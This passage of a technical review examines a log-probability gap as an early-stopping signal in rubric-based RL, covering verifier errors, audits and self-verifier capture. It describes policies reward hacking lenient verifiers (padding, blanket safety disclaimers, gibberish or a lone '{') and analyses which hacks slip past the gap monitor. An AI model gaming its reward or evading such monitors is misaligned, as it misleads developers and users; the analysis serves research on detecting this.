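A better test would leave out the early rise. From step 200 onwards, the correlation between $f$ and the medical reference reward is −0.13. If the gap's correlation stayed high over the same steps, that would be evidence that it follows the changes that matter for stopping. The published correlations cover whole runs, so they don't show whether this happens. The test would need several runs, because a 475-step run has only 12 checkpoints from step 200 onwards, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count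 as independent observations.

The evidence for the gap therefore comes mainly from where it peaked and from the contrast between weak and strong verifiers, and the correlations add little.

### How certain are the peaks?

The reference reward is nearly flat around its maximum, so small errors can move the peak by many steps. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the medical reward peaks at step 250, but in their table it is 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350. If the table is right, the gap picked a stopping point 100 steps before the peak in this run instead of matching it exactly, though stopping there would lower the reward by only 0.0003.

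The science run is even less certain. Its reference reward fell by 0.0047 between step 250 and step 450, but it changed by −0.0140, +0.0118, −0.0080 and +0.0055 between consecutive rows of the table, so the overall fall is smaller than any single change. This looks like a noisy plateau, and it isn't clear that there was a decline for the gap to detect.

The bigger uncertainty is how much the results would change if someone trained the models again. Each run depends on random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the responses the policy samples, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Mahmoud and colleagues ran one seed per configuration because of the cost. A 7B run occupied 16 high-end GPUs for about a day and a half, and the 32B run occupied 32 for about four days. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they measure how much the scores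 depend on the choice of prompts but not how much the scores would vary between training runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a separate study of rubric-based RL, gives a rough idea of that difference. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with three seeds and got a HealthBench score of 32.1 ± 1.2 points out of 100. The fall in the weak-verifier run of Mahmoud and colleagues was 1.5 points, only slightly more than this spread. The spread may somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the fall, because a seed that is better or worse than average throughout a run would not affect the size of a fall within it. Even so, with another seed the fall could easily be twice as large or absent, and the peak could move too.

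There is better evidence that the decline itself is real. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), from the same team at Scale AI, trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on the same medical and science data. They used nearly the same settings, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. According to a stronger grader, GPT-5.4, all four runs peaked before the end of training, and the 7B model then lost 1.3 points in medicine and 2.7 points in science. This makes it unlikely that the late decline was an accident of one seed, but they did not measure the gap, so we don't know whether it would have turned at the right time in these runs.

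They also trained two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Late in training, these models' scores from the stronger grader fell less than the other models' scores did. The gap would have to stay close to its peak in such runs to avoid a false alarm, and nobody has tested whether it does.

### The panel and the gap share a rubric

The panel grades each response against the same rubric that the researchers put in the policy's context to compute the gap, so some agreement between the grades and the gap is built in. Both depend on how far the policy has moved towards the content the rubric requires, and neither is likely to reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the verifier's errors but poor evidence about faults in the rubric.

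HealthBench reduces this problem because physicians wrote its criteria separately, but it doesn't remove it, because most of these criteria also reward an answer for including something. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows why this matters, using HealthBench's two sets of criteria, one written for each individual case and one that physicians agreed on for general use. The general criteria include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. During training, the score on the case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the general criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

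Most of that fall came early. When the researchers retrained the models and tracked them on 300 prompts, the score on the general criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. If Mahmoud and colleagues' medical models behaved similarly, the best checkpoint by these criteria would come long before step 250, while the gap was still closing. They may not have, because the two studies used different models and training verifiers, although both trained on medical prompts from RubricHub. Neither study compared the gap with scores on these criteria.

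Rezaei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a run much closer to the original. They had GPT-5.4 extract the medical claims from their 7B model's HealthBench answers and judge whether each was true. The share of false claims was 30.5% before training, 42.7% at step 200 and 45.1% at step 450, so more than four fifths of the increase had happened by step 200. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.4 relied on its own knowledge to judge the claims. Still, a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have wanted to stop much earlier than the gap suggests.

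Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gap peaks near the point where better graders rate the policy highest against the rubric. Whether the answers are also best at that point depends on the rubric.

### What the length control excludes

In the medical runs, the gap closed more steadily where responses grew less. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same in science, where responses grew to 2.4 times their original length with the weak verifier and 1.6 times with the strong one. The gap closed more steadily with the strong verifier.

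This rules out the idea that longer responses always shrink the gap, but responses may still have first approached the length of the rubric-conditioned ones and then exceeded it. Before training, the policy probably writes shorter answers from the prompt alone than when it also has a long list of criteria to cover. Longer responses would then bring the prompt-only policy closer to the rubric-conditioned one, but the gap would widen again if they grew past the rubric-conditioned length. In each domain, responses grew most with the weak verifier, which is also where the gap reversed or flattened.

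For example, suppose a rubric-conditioned response ends after 500 tokens, and the prompt-only policy at first assigns a probability of 0.5 to ending there. Later in training, the policy has learned to write much longer answers and assigns this ending a probability of 0.01. That token's log-probability falls by 3.9, which lowers the average over the response by about 0.008. This drop is small compared with a starting gap of perhaps a few tenths, but the gap changes slowly near its peak, so the drop could move the peak by a checkpoint or two. Longer answers may also be organised differently from the first paragraph onward, which would add to the effect.

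Plotting the length of both kinds of response at every checkpoint would be an easy way to check for this. If the gap turns at about the point where prompt-only responses become longer than rubric-conditioned ones, length is a plausible cause. A stronger test would be to limit response length during training and see whether the gap still turns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar experiment, but on answer quality rather than the gap. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the general physician criteria was only 27.1, compared with 26.0 without the change. Length was therefore not the main cause of the quality loss in that study, which makes it somewhat less likely that length alone would explain a turn in the gap.

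### Replications

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the gap. Rezaei and colleagues cite the original paper and describe the gap as similar to the difference between teacher and student that their method reduces, but they report no new measurements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites the original paper for its findings on reward hacking and doesn't test the gap either.

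All six runs also used models from one family, Qwen2.5. Another family might respond differently to a rubric in its context, which would change what the gap measures. Rezaei and colleagues trained two models from other families, OLMo-2 and Mistral, but only with their distillation method. They left out the matching RL runs because of the cost of grading every response.

In the closest later work, *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a related quantity to decide when to remove a teacher rather than when to stop training. They combined GRPO with distillation from the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model that sees the rubric. During training they measured the KL divergence between the teacher and the policy on a selection of the policy's own responses. Once it had almost stopped falling, they removed the teacher and continued with GRPO alone. For Qwen3-1.7B on medical prompts,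 the divergence fell by about two thirds before it flattened, and they removed the teacher after step 171.

The policy's validation score kept rising after that. The divergence was a correct sign that the policy had little left to learn from the teacher, but RL could still improve it. The validation score came from the same grader as the training reward, though, so some of the later improvement may not be real. The divergence also differs from the gap in important ways, because the teacher never changes and training directly reduces the divergence. Still, the result is a reason not to stop a run just because the gap has gone flat. A gap that clearly widens again is better evidence that the policy has stopped improving, but this happened in at most four of Mahmoud and colleagues' six runs.

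## Why can a model's own probabilities say anything about quality?

Developers compute the gap from the policy's parameters, and in all six runs of Mahmoud and colleagues it peaked within 100 steps of the highest reference reward. Yet *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the complete record of a training run, including the policy's parameters and probabilities, can be exactly the same whether or not some of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. This is an argument that a model's probabilities can't indicate quality. Both results can be right, because the gap relies on an assumption that is not part of the theorem.

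### One record, several possible truths

The theorem concerns a verifier that stays the same throughout training and either accepts a response ($R = 1$) or rejects it ($R = 0$). Each response is also either correct ($c = 1$) or incorrect ($c = 0$), but nobody reveals this during training. The verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which leaves three groups: correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected responses $N$. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the policy's probabilities of producing a correct response and an accepted error, the average reward is

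$$p = p_G + p_H$$

Training raises this sum, and the reward is the same however the sum divides between the two groups.

Let $q = p_H / p$ be the share of accepted responses that are errors. The probability of a correct response is then $p_G = p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training. The first term is the gain from getting more responses accepted, and the second is the loss from a growing share of errors. Correctness falls when the loss is larger. In simulations of a very simple policy, the researchers varied the share of errors among accepted responses at the start. With a share of 10%, correctness rose throughout. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. The reward went up in all three cases.

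This example shows why we can't tell from the record which case applies. Suppose a prompt asks how long to hold a minor burn under cool water, and a lenient verifier accepts any answer that gives a duration. The table gives invented probabilities for the policy's answers at three checkpoints. The last three rows show how often the policy is right, depending on which of the accepted answers are correct.

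| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Twenty minutes" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "Ten seconds" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Probability of an answer without a duration | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| **Average reward** | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Correct, if both durations are right | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Correct, if only "Twenty minutes" is right | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Correct, if only "Ten seconds" is right | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

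The verifier gives the same rewards in all three cases, and the algorithm responds only to rewards, so the probabilities are the same too. But the best checkpoint is the middle one if only "Twenty minutes" is right, and the last one otherwise. A stopping rule that uses only the record picks the same checkpoint in every case, so it must be wrong in at least one. Most readers know that ten seconds isn't long enough, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

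### The three propositions

The general proof works the same way. Let $L_t$ be the record up to time $t$, which includes the prompts, responses, verdicts, policy parameters and anything a developer can calculate from them. Suppose two runs have the same starting policy and the same random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Both policies write the same first response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. The policies therefore remain identical at every later step.

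Proposition 4.1 states this as an equality between probability distributions, to allow for the randomness in training:

$$\mathrm{Law}_{c=R}(L_t) = \mathrm{Law}_{c=c_1}(L_t)$$

Here $c = R$ means that every accepted answer is correct, and $c_1$ is any rule under which some accepted answers are wrong. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

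Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find them. Every rule $c_1$ has an opposite, $c_2 = R - c_1$, which swaps the correct responses with the accepted errors, as the last two rows of the table do. Let $\hat c$ be a monitor's guess about whether one particular accepted response is correct. The guess doesn't depend on which rule is true, and it is right under exactly one of the two, so

$$\Pr_{c_1}(\hat c \neq c_1) + \Pr_{c_2}(\hat c \neq c_2) = 1$$

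By Proposition 4.2, the monitor's error probability is one half or more under at least one of the two rules, which is no better than a coin toss.

Proposition 4.3 covers methods that try to correct the training. A successful correction makes accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer ($\dot p_H < 0$ and $\dot p_G \ge 0$). The two rules swap these groups, so a correction that succeeds under one fails under the other. This also applies to the usual penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move but doesn't determine the direction.

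The rubric runs differ from this set-up in two ways, but the problem remains. First, rubric rewards are fractions instead of yes or no. The comparison between two runs still holds because it requires only that the rewards don't depend on which answers are truly correct. Second, real verifiers also reject some good content. GPT-4o-mini, for example, withheld credit that the panel's majority gave on 6.8% of medical criteria. Allowing for such mistakes only adds to the rules that could be true.

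### What the gap assumes

Neither paper discusses how the theorem and the gap fit together, so the following explanation is an inference from both.

Suppose the rubric for the burn question requires a duration of about twenty minutes, and the policy always answers "Twenty minutes" when it sees the rubric. If we ignore the division by length, the gap is the logarithm of the prompt-only probability of "Twenty minutes". It goes from −1.61 at the start to −1.05 in the middle and −1.39 at the end, so we would pick the middle checkpoint.

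As the theorem requires, the gap has these values whichever answers are correct. It picks the best checkpoint if only "Twenty minutes" is right and the wrong one in the other two cases. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that the policy answers better when it sees the rubric $C$. Written out for checkpoint $t$, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x, C)}(c = 1) \;>\; \Pr_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}(c = 1)$$

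If this holds at every checkpoint, it rules out both cases in which the gap fails. If only "Ten seconds" were right, the rubric-conditioned policy would always be wrong. If both answers were right, the prompt-only policy would always be right by the end of training, so the rubric couldn't improve on it.

The propositions in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* rule out a monitor that works under every correctness rule compatible with the verifier, but not one that works on particular tasks. The researchers note that extra knowledge about a task can exclude some of these rules, which removes the obstacle but doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. The assumption is enough in the burn example because the verifier accepts only two answers. With a realistic number of possible responses, the rubric could improve answers on average while the policy got better or worse in some way that the rubric doesn't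 mention, and the gap could then peak at the wrong time.

### Is the rubric extra information, or part of the verifier?

One could object that the rubric isn't extra knowledge, because the training verifier reads it to produce the reward. That makes the rubric part of the verifier, which the theorem already holds fixed. On this view, the gap is another statistic of the training set-up, and the theorem fully applies to it.

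The objection is correct about the rubric's text. Adding it to the record would not change the proof, since the wording would be the same whichever answers were correct. The belief that the rubric describes good answers is what excludes some of the rules, and that belief has to come from somewhere else, such as trust in whoever wrote the rubric.

But the rubric can contain information that the verifier's verdicts lack. In the burn example, the criterion requires about twenty minutes, while the lenient verifier accepts any duration, so only the criterion can separate the two answers, however many verdicts are collected. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria demanding a specific assertion carried 49.4% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics. One example requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Such a criterion supplies part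 of a good answer as well as describing it. RubricHub generated these rubrics automatically from reference responses, so they contained information about correctness from someone else's answers before training began.

The gap therefore uses outside judgment, though it needs no grader during the run. It relies on the policy's interpretation of the rubric instead of the verifier's, which helps only if the policy doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose training against the lenient verifier taught the policy that any duration satisfies the criterion. The policy might then answer "Ten seconds" even with the rubric in its context, and the gap would narrow as the error spread. There is some reason to expect the policy to do better, because including something when told to may be easier than noticing that it is missing from a long answer, and the weak verifier's most common mistake was overlooking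 missing parts. Whether the policy does avoid these mistakes has to be tested.

### Does the policy answer better with the rubric?

The best evidence is the panel's grades for rubric-conditioned responses in the two 7B runs with the weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled one such response to each of 300 prompts at ten checkpoints. The table shows the scores at five of them and how far they exceeded the prompt-only scores.

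| Step | Medical, with rubric | Lead over prompt-only | Science, with rubric | Lead over prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.753 | 0.508 | 0.653 | 0.350 |
| 150 | 0.816 | 0.458 | 0.669 | 0.330 |
| 250 | 0.825 | 0.446 | 0.679 | 0.322 |
| 350 | 0.829 | 0.450 | 0.686 | 0.331 |
| 450 | 0.822 | 0.462 | 0.688 | 0.336 |

Across all ten checkpoints, the rubric-conditioned scores were higher than the prompt-only scores, staying between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even before training, the policy scored higher with the rubric than it ever did without the rubric after training.

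The lead was smallest at step 250 in both runs. In the medical run, the gap was also closest to zero at that step, so the two contexts were most alike in both score and probability at the same checkpoint. We would expect this if the gap follows quality. However, the medical run's lead was only 0.004 larger at step 350, a difference that is probably within the noise of grading one response per prompt.

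Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the prompt-only policy was catching up with a fixed, high-quality target. The scores support the target's high quality better than they support the rest of this conclusion. The target's lead over the policy shrank by only 12% in medicine and 8% in science. One likely reason is that the rubrics contain facts the policy wouldn't produce unaided.

The quality of the rubric-conditioned responses also changed slightly during training. Between steps 250 and 450 of the science run, their lead over the prompt-only responses grew by 0.014. About two thirds of this increase came from better rubric-conditioned responses and a third from worse prompt-only ones. If the log-probability gap followed the same pattern, it could widen late in a run without much decline in the answers that users receive. In the medical run, the rubric-conditioned score fell slightly over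 the same steps, so the lead grew only because the prompt-only responses got worse, and a warning would have been justified.

Rezaei and colleagues provide evidence from more models. They measured how much the rubric raised four models' scores, on a 100-point scale, before any RL.

| Model | Medical, without rubric | Medical, with rubric | Science, without rubric | Science, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
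| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

The increases range from 31 to 46 points. Their exact size is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same models' scores without the rubric as 5 to 9 points lower, but a discrepancy that small couldn't explain the increases. The lift was also big enough for the researchers to use as a training signal. That doesn't independently confirm the result, though, because both papers come from Scale AI and use the same rubric dataset, and all of the models are Qwen models.

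Meeting a rubric is also different from giving a better answer. In both papers, the graders checked the responses against the same criteria the model had just seen. High scores therefore show that the models followed the rubric, which is only part of the assumption. In a direct test, judges without the rubric would choose between rubric-conditioned and prompt-only responses from the same checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges without the rubric, but to compare trained models with the original one.

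### The check needs an external judge

Mahmoud and colleagues needed a grading panel to check whether they could trust the gap, and the panel graded 3,000 rubric-conditioned responses per run. The same amount of grading would have covered 300 prompt-only responses at each of the ten checkpoints, enough to measure the reference reward directly. Grading rubric-conditioned responses just to justify using the gap therefore makes little sense for a single run.

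The check is more useful if its result carries over to other runs. A developer could grade rubric-conditioned responses in one run and then rely on the gap in later runs with similar models, rubrics and training settings. How similar they need to be is unknown. The developer would need to grade some later checkpoints as well as the starting model, because RL could change how the policy uses a rubric.

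Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel by comparing its verdicts with about 3,000 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each domain. Agreement was about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The responses in this check came from GPT-4 models and the rubrics from another source, so the score measures how well the panel grades in general, not how well it graded these particular runs.

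### What audits add

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes a more direct way past the theorem by auditing some of the accepted responses, which means checking whether they are correct. If an audit shows that "Ten seconds" is wrong, that rules out two of the three cases in the burn example, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how the policy uses a rubric.

The researchers use audits both to decide when to stop training and to change the training itself. The obvious way to change it is to lower the probability of the errors that the audits find, but this can also make correct responses less likely, because a policy uses the same parameters for all its responses. In one of their simulations, this method initially lowered the probability of both errors and correct responses.

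Their solution, projected audit correction, removes the part of the push that would affect the total acceptance rate. If $g$ is the direction in which the verifier's reward pushes the parameters, and $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the errors found by audits, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda \left(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right) \nabla p_{H_A}$$

where $\nabla p_{H_A}$ is the direction that would increase those errors fastest, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The bracket removes any component of the push that lies along $g$. To a first approximation, the correction then leaves $p_G + p_H$ unchanged, so any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct responses. If the audits cover all the errors the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards them, errors become rarer and correct responses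 become more common.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task the model could cheat on. It had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before RL, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without the correction.

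| Training method | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With correction, auditing every accepted response | 97.2% |
| With correction, auditing a quarter of them | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so the training reward was almost perfect, but nearly every answer was wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them. The results are averages over five seeds.

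This test favoured audits because the task had one simple form of cheating, which the model had learned before RL, and a program could label every answer without error. Open-ended medical answers can have many different faults, and even experts may disagree about them. The number of judgments needed is another obstacle. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy generated about a million responses during training, so auditing a quarter of them would require about 250,000 reliable judgments. A lower rate might be enough, but the researchers who tested audits tried nothing below 25% on the language model. They also warn that sparse audits make the estimated correction noisy, so an individual update may fail to reduce errors.

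## When does the gap mislead?

Measuring the gap doesn't require audits, but it does depend on the rubric and on how the policy uses it. The gap can keep closing while the answers get worse if the rubric omits something important, the rubric-conditioned policy gets worse, the policy hacks with responses unlike its ordinary ones, or the training method itself pushes the gap towards zero.

### The rubric leaves out what matters

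In the strong-verifier medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap and the reference reward both peaked late, so by either measure the final model was close to the best one. But the panel's judges preferred the final model's answers only when they had the rubric, on 85.8% of prompts, and preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

In the comparison without the rubric, each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the averages. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.01 from the difference between the scores shown.

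| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and the average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors rather than measuring the share of claims that are wrong, so an answer with three times as many claims tends to score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before. The size of the preference for the untrained model is therefore debatable. But users have to read the longer answers and may act on the extra errors, so the decline is probably real.

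The make-up of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to every answer without making its advice safer. The share of these criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained model slightly lower on safety.

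The way the gap works implies that it misses this failure, though Mahmoud and colleagues don't say so. The rubric-conditioned policy is the standard, and a rubric that mostly lists things to include encourages long answers with many claims. If those answers are too long or contain more errors, the gap closes as the prompt-only policy picks up the same faults. How far the rubric-conditioned answers share these faults is unknown, because the judges without the rubric never rated them.

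The overall rating fell less in the same comparison on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That can't explain the ratings, because these judges saw no rubric and the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases. Answer length is a more plausible reason, since answers grew 1.7 times longer on HealthBench prompts and 2.8 times longer on the others.

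Rubrics with more penalties might help, but common ways of writing rubrics keep penalties small. For example, the instructions for generating rubrics in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) allow up to 5 points for something an answer should include, but only −1 or −2 for a pitfall. Increasing the pitfall weights would change the reward without directly changing how the gap is measured, because the policy's context lists the criteria without their weights. Adding criteria would change both the reward and how the gap is measured.

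A developer could add general requirements, such as avoiding padding, to the context only when measuring the gap. If the policy followed them, its rubric-conditioned answers would be shorter, and the gap might widen as the prompt-only answers became more padded. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would do little about false claims, because telling a model to be accurate doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks. A more reliable check is to have judges without the rubric compare a few checkpoints, though this again requires an external judge.

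### The standard of comparison moves

The gap can't distinguish a policy that has learned to do what the rubric asks from one that has stopped using the rubric, because both log-probabilities come from the same weights and every training update can change both. In the burn example, suppose the policy writes "for" before the duration with probability 0.8 when it sees the rubric and 0.1 when it doesn't. If we treat this as a choice between "for" and anything else, the KL divergence at that token is 1.36 nats. If training makes the policy worse at following rubrics, so that the first probability falls to 0.3 while the second stays at 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.15 nats. It would fall by the same amount if the policy learned to give the duration without seeing the rubric, so that the first probability stayed at 0.8 and the second rose to about 0.53.

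The panel's grades for rubric-conditioned responses make this unlikely in the two 7B runs with the weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the check for the strong-verifier runs or the larger models. They argue that the risk is lower with a strong verifier, which is reasonable but untested.

The best evidence on how training changes a model's own judgments comes from image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a model that generates images and judges whether they match a prompt. They trained it by RL to raise its own score, comparing a version whose judge shared the weights being updated with one whose judge kept its original weights. They ran five seeds of each version and measured image quality with three outside scoring models.

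| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score for its own images | rose | rose |
| Outside scorers' rating | fell | fell |
| Change on GenEval, a test of whether images match prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Judge's accuracy on a fixed set of image pairs | stayed at 0.812 | fell to 0.630 |

The last row isolates the change in the judge. Before training, Chen and Pan built pairs of a good and a bad image for the same prompt, then had the judge score those same pairs at every checkpoint. The row reports AUC, the probability that the judge scores a good image above a bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance as a side effect of training the generator, although the algorithm never adjusted the weights to change the judge's scores.

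The parallel with the gap is limited. Chen and Pan used the model's own score as the reward, so the generator could raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the reward came from a separate verifier, and nothing directly rewarded a smaller gap. But the algorithm didn't have to target the shared judge to damage it, so a similar side effect could change how a language model uses a rubric.

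### Would a frozen copy fix the comparison?

An obvious remedy is to replace the moving standard with the untrained policy $\pi_0$. The developer samples responses once from $\pi_0$ with the rubric in its context, then computes

$$\Delta_t^{\text{frozen}} = \text{mean of } \frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}, \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

The second log-probability never changes, so this frozen gap is the prompt-only policy's average log-probability for a fixed set of responses, shifted by a constant. It also takes less compute, because each new checkpoint needs 3,000 scorings and no generated text.

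The frozen gap can change for reasons unrelated to answer quality. Suppose the original policy chooses between two equally good words with probability 0.5 each, and RL makes it choose the first one 95% of the time. The average log-probability that the policy assigns to the original policy's choices falls from −0.69 to −1.52, so the frozen gap widens by 0.83 at that token. The ordinary gap wouldn't change if the rubric-conditioned policy developed the same preference. RL often makes a policy's wording more consistent, so the frozen gap could reverse direction before the answers stop improving.

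The frozen judge in Chen and Pan's study had a related problem. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between this judge and the outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried updating the judge on the model's own scores and freezing it again, but each of five rounds restored less agreement than the previous one. Locking the judge after a short warm-up and replacing its score with an outside score for one image in sixteen did work. The lock prevented further damage to the judge, but the generator still needed the outside scores to improve. Its GenEval score rose from 0.495 before training to 0.544 with the lock and the outside scores, but fell to 0.449 with the lock alone.

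Self-distillation involves the same choice between a fixed and a moving standard. In self-distillation, a policy learns to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra information. This copy, called the teacher, can keep its original weights, use the policy's current weights, or use a moving average of the policy's weights, which changes more slowly.

- In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), training diverged when the teacher used the current weights. A frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results than a moving average. *ReTeach* (2026) reports the same pattern, and a moving average also beat a fixed teacher in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026).
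- In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen teacher worked best. Moving the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the policy's at each update caused both safety and general ability to collapse.
- Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, also froze the teacher, because a teacher and student with shared weights adapted to each other in a degenerate way.

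The current weights weren't the best choice for the teacher in any of these studies, and the ordinary gap uses them on both sides. However, these methods train the policy to match the teacher, which puts much more pressure on the comparison than measuring it does. The studies are a reason to check the gap for drift, but they don't show that drift is common when a developer only measures the gap.

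Plotting both the ordinary gap and the frozen one would be an easy precaution. If both turn at about the same step, a decline in the rubric-conditioned policy is an unlikely explanation, since it can't affect the frozen gap. If the ordinary gap keeps closing while the frozen one widens, either the rubric-conditioned policy has got worse or the policy's wording has changed. Grading a small sample of rubric-conditioned responses would help show which.

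Developers could also adopt Chen and Pan's method of using fixed pairs. Before training, they would collect a good and a bad answer to each of several hundred prompts. At every checkpoint, they would measure how often the policy, with the rubric in its context, gives the good answer a higher per-token log-probability than the bad one. A decline would suggest that the policy is getting worse at using the rubric. The pairs need labels only once, but the two answers in each pair should be similar in length and style so that differences in these don't skew the result.

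### The hack is a separate kind of response

The gap is much less sensitive to hacks that replace whole answers than to hacks that change the content of ordinary answers. The extreme example, a policy that writes gibberish 40% of the time, follows a general formula.

Let $q$ be the prompt-only policy before the hack. Suppose a share $e$ of its probability then moves to hacked responses that the rubric-conditioned policy almost never writes, while the relative probabilities of ordinary responses stay the same. If $h$ is the distribution over hacked responses, the new policy is

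$$q'(y) = (1-e)\,q(y) + e\,h(y)$$

The gap uses only responses sampled with the rubric, and for these $h(y)$ is close to zero. Their log-probability therefore changes by $\log(1-e)$. For responses of $T$ tokens, the gap falls by

$$\frac{-\log(1-e)}{T}$$

The table applies this formula to 500-token responses.

| Share of responses that are hacks | Fall in log-probability, whole response | Fall in the gap, per token |
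|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0014 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 0.0046 |
| 99% | 4.605 | 0.0092 |

Even when nine out of ten answers are hacks, the gap falls by less than 0.005. That is small compared with a starting gap of perhaps a few tenths, and less than a quarter of the largest rounding discrepancy that Li and colleagues found between two engines. If the remaining ordinary answers were still moving towards the rubric, the gap could keep closing while hacks became most of the answers.

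Most of the hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues observed was of a different kind. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited criteria, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a broadly matching topic. All three errors can occur in an otherwise ordinary answer.

This kind of hack can have a much larger effect on the gap. The sampled rubrics averaged about 26 criteria. Suppose a 500-token rubric-conditioned answer meets 26 criteria, each through one decisive word, and each word's prompt-only probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The answer's prompt-only log-probability then falls by $26 \times \log(0.5/0.2) = 23.8$, or 0.048 per token. That is about ten times the effect of a separate hack that appears in 90% of responses.

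The six runs therefore tested the gap mainly on hacks it is well suited to detect. They give little reason to expect it to work for the lists of trains in Helff and colleagues' experiment, or for the single "{" that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier.

Sampling from the prompt-only policy instead would help with some of these. Suppose 10% of its answers are a single "{", which the rubric-conditioned policy writes once in a million responses. The log-probabilities of that answer differ by $\log(0.1/10^{-6}) = 11.5$, all at one token, where a difference of a few tenths is normal. But if the hack is 500 tokens of gibberish, and the two contexts differ only in how likely the policy is to start writing it, the same 11.5 averages to 0.023 per token. An ordinary answer could easily differ by more per token.

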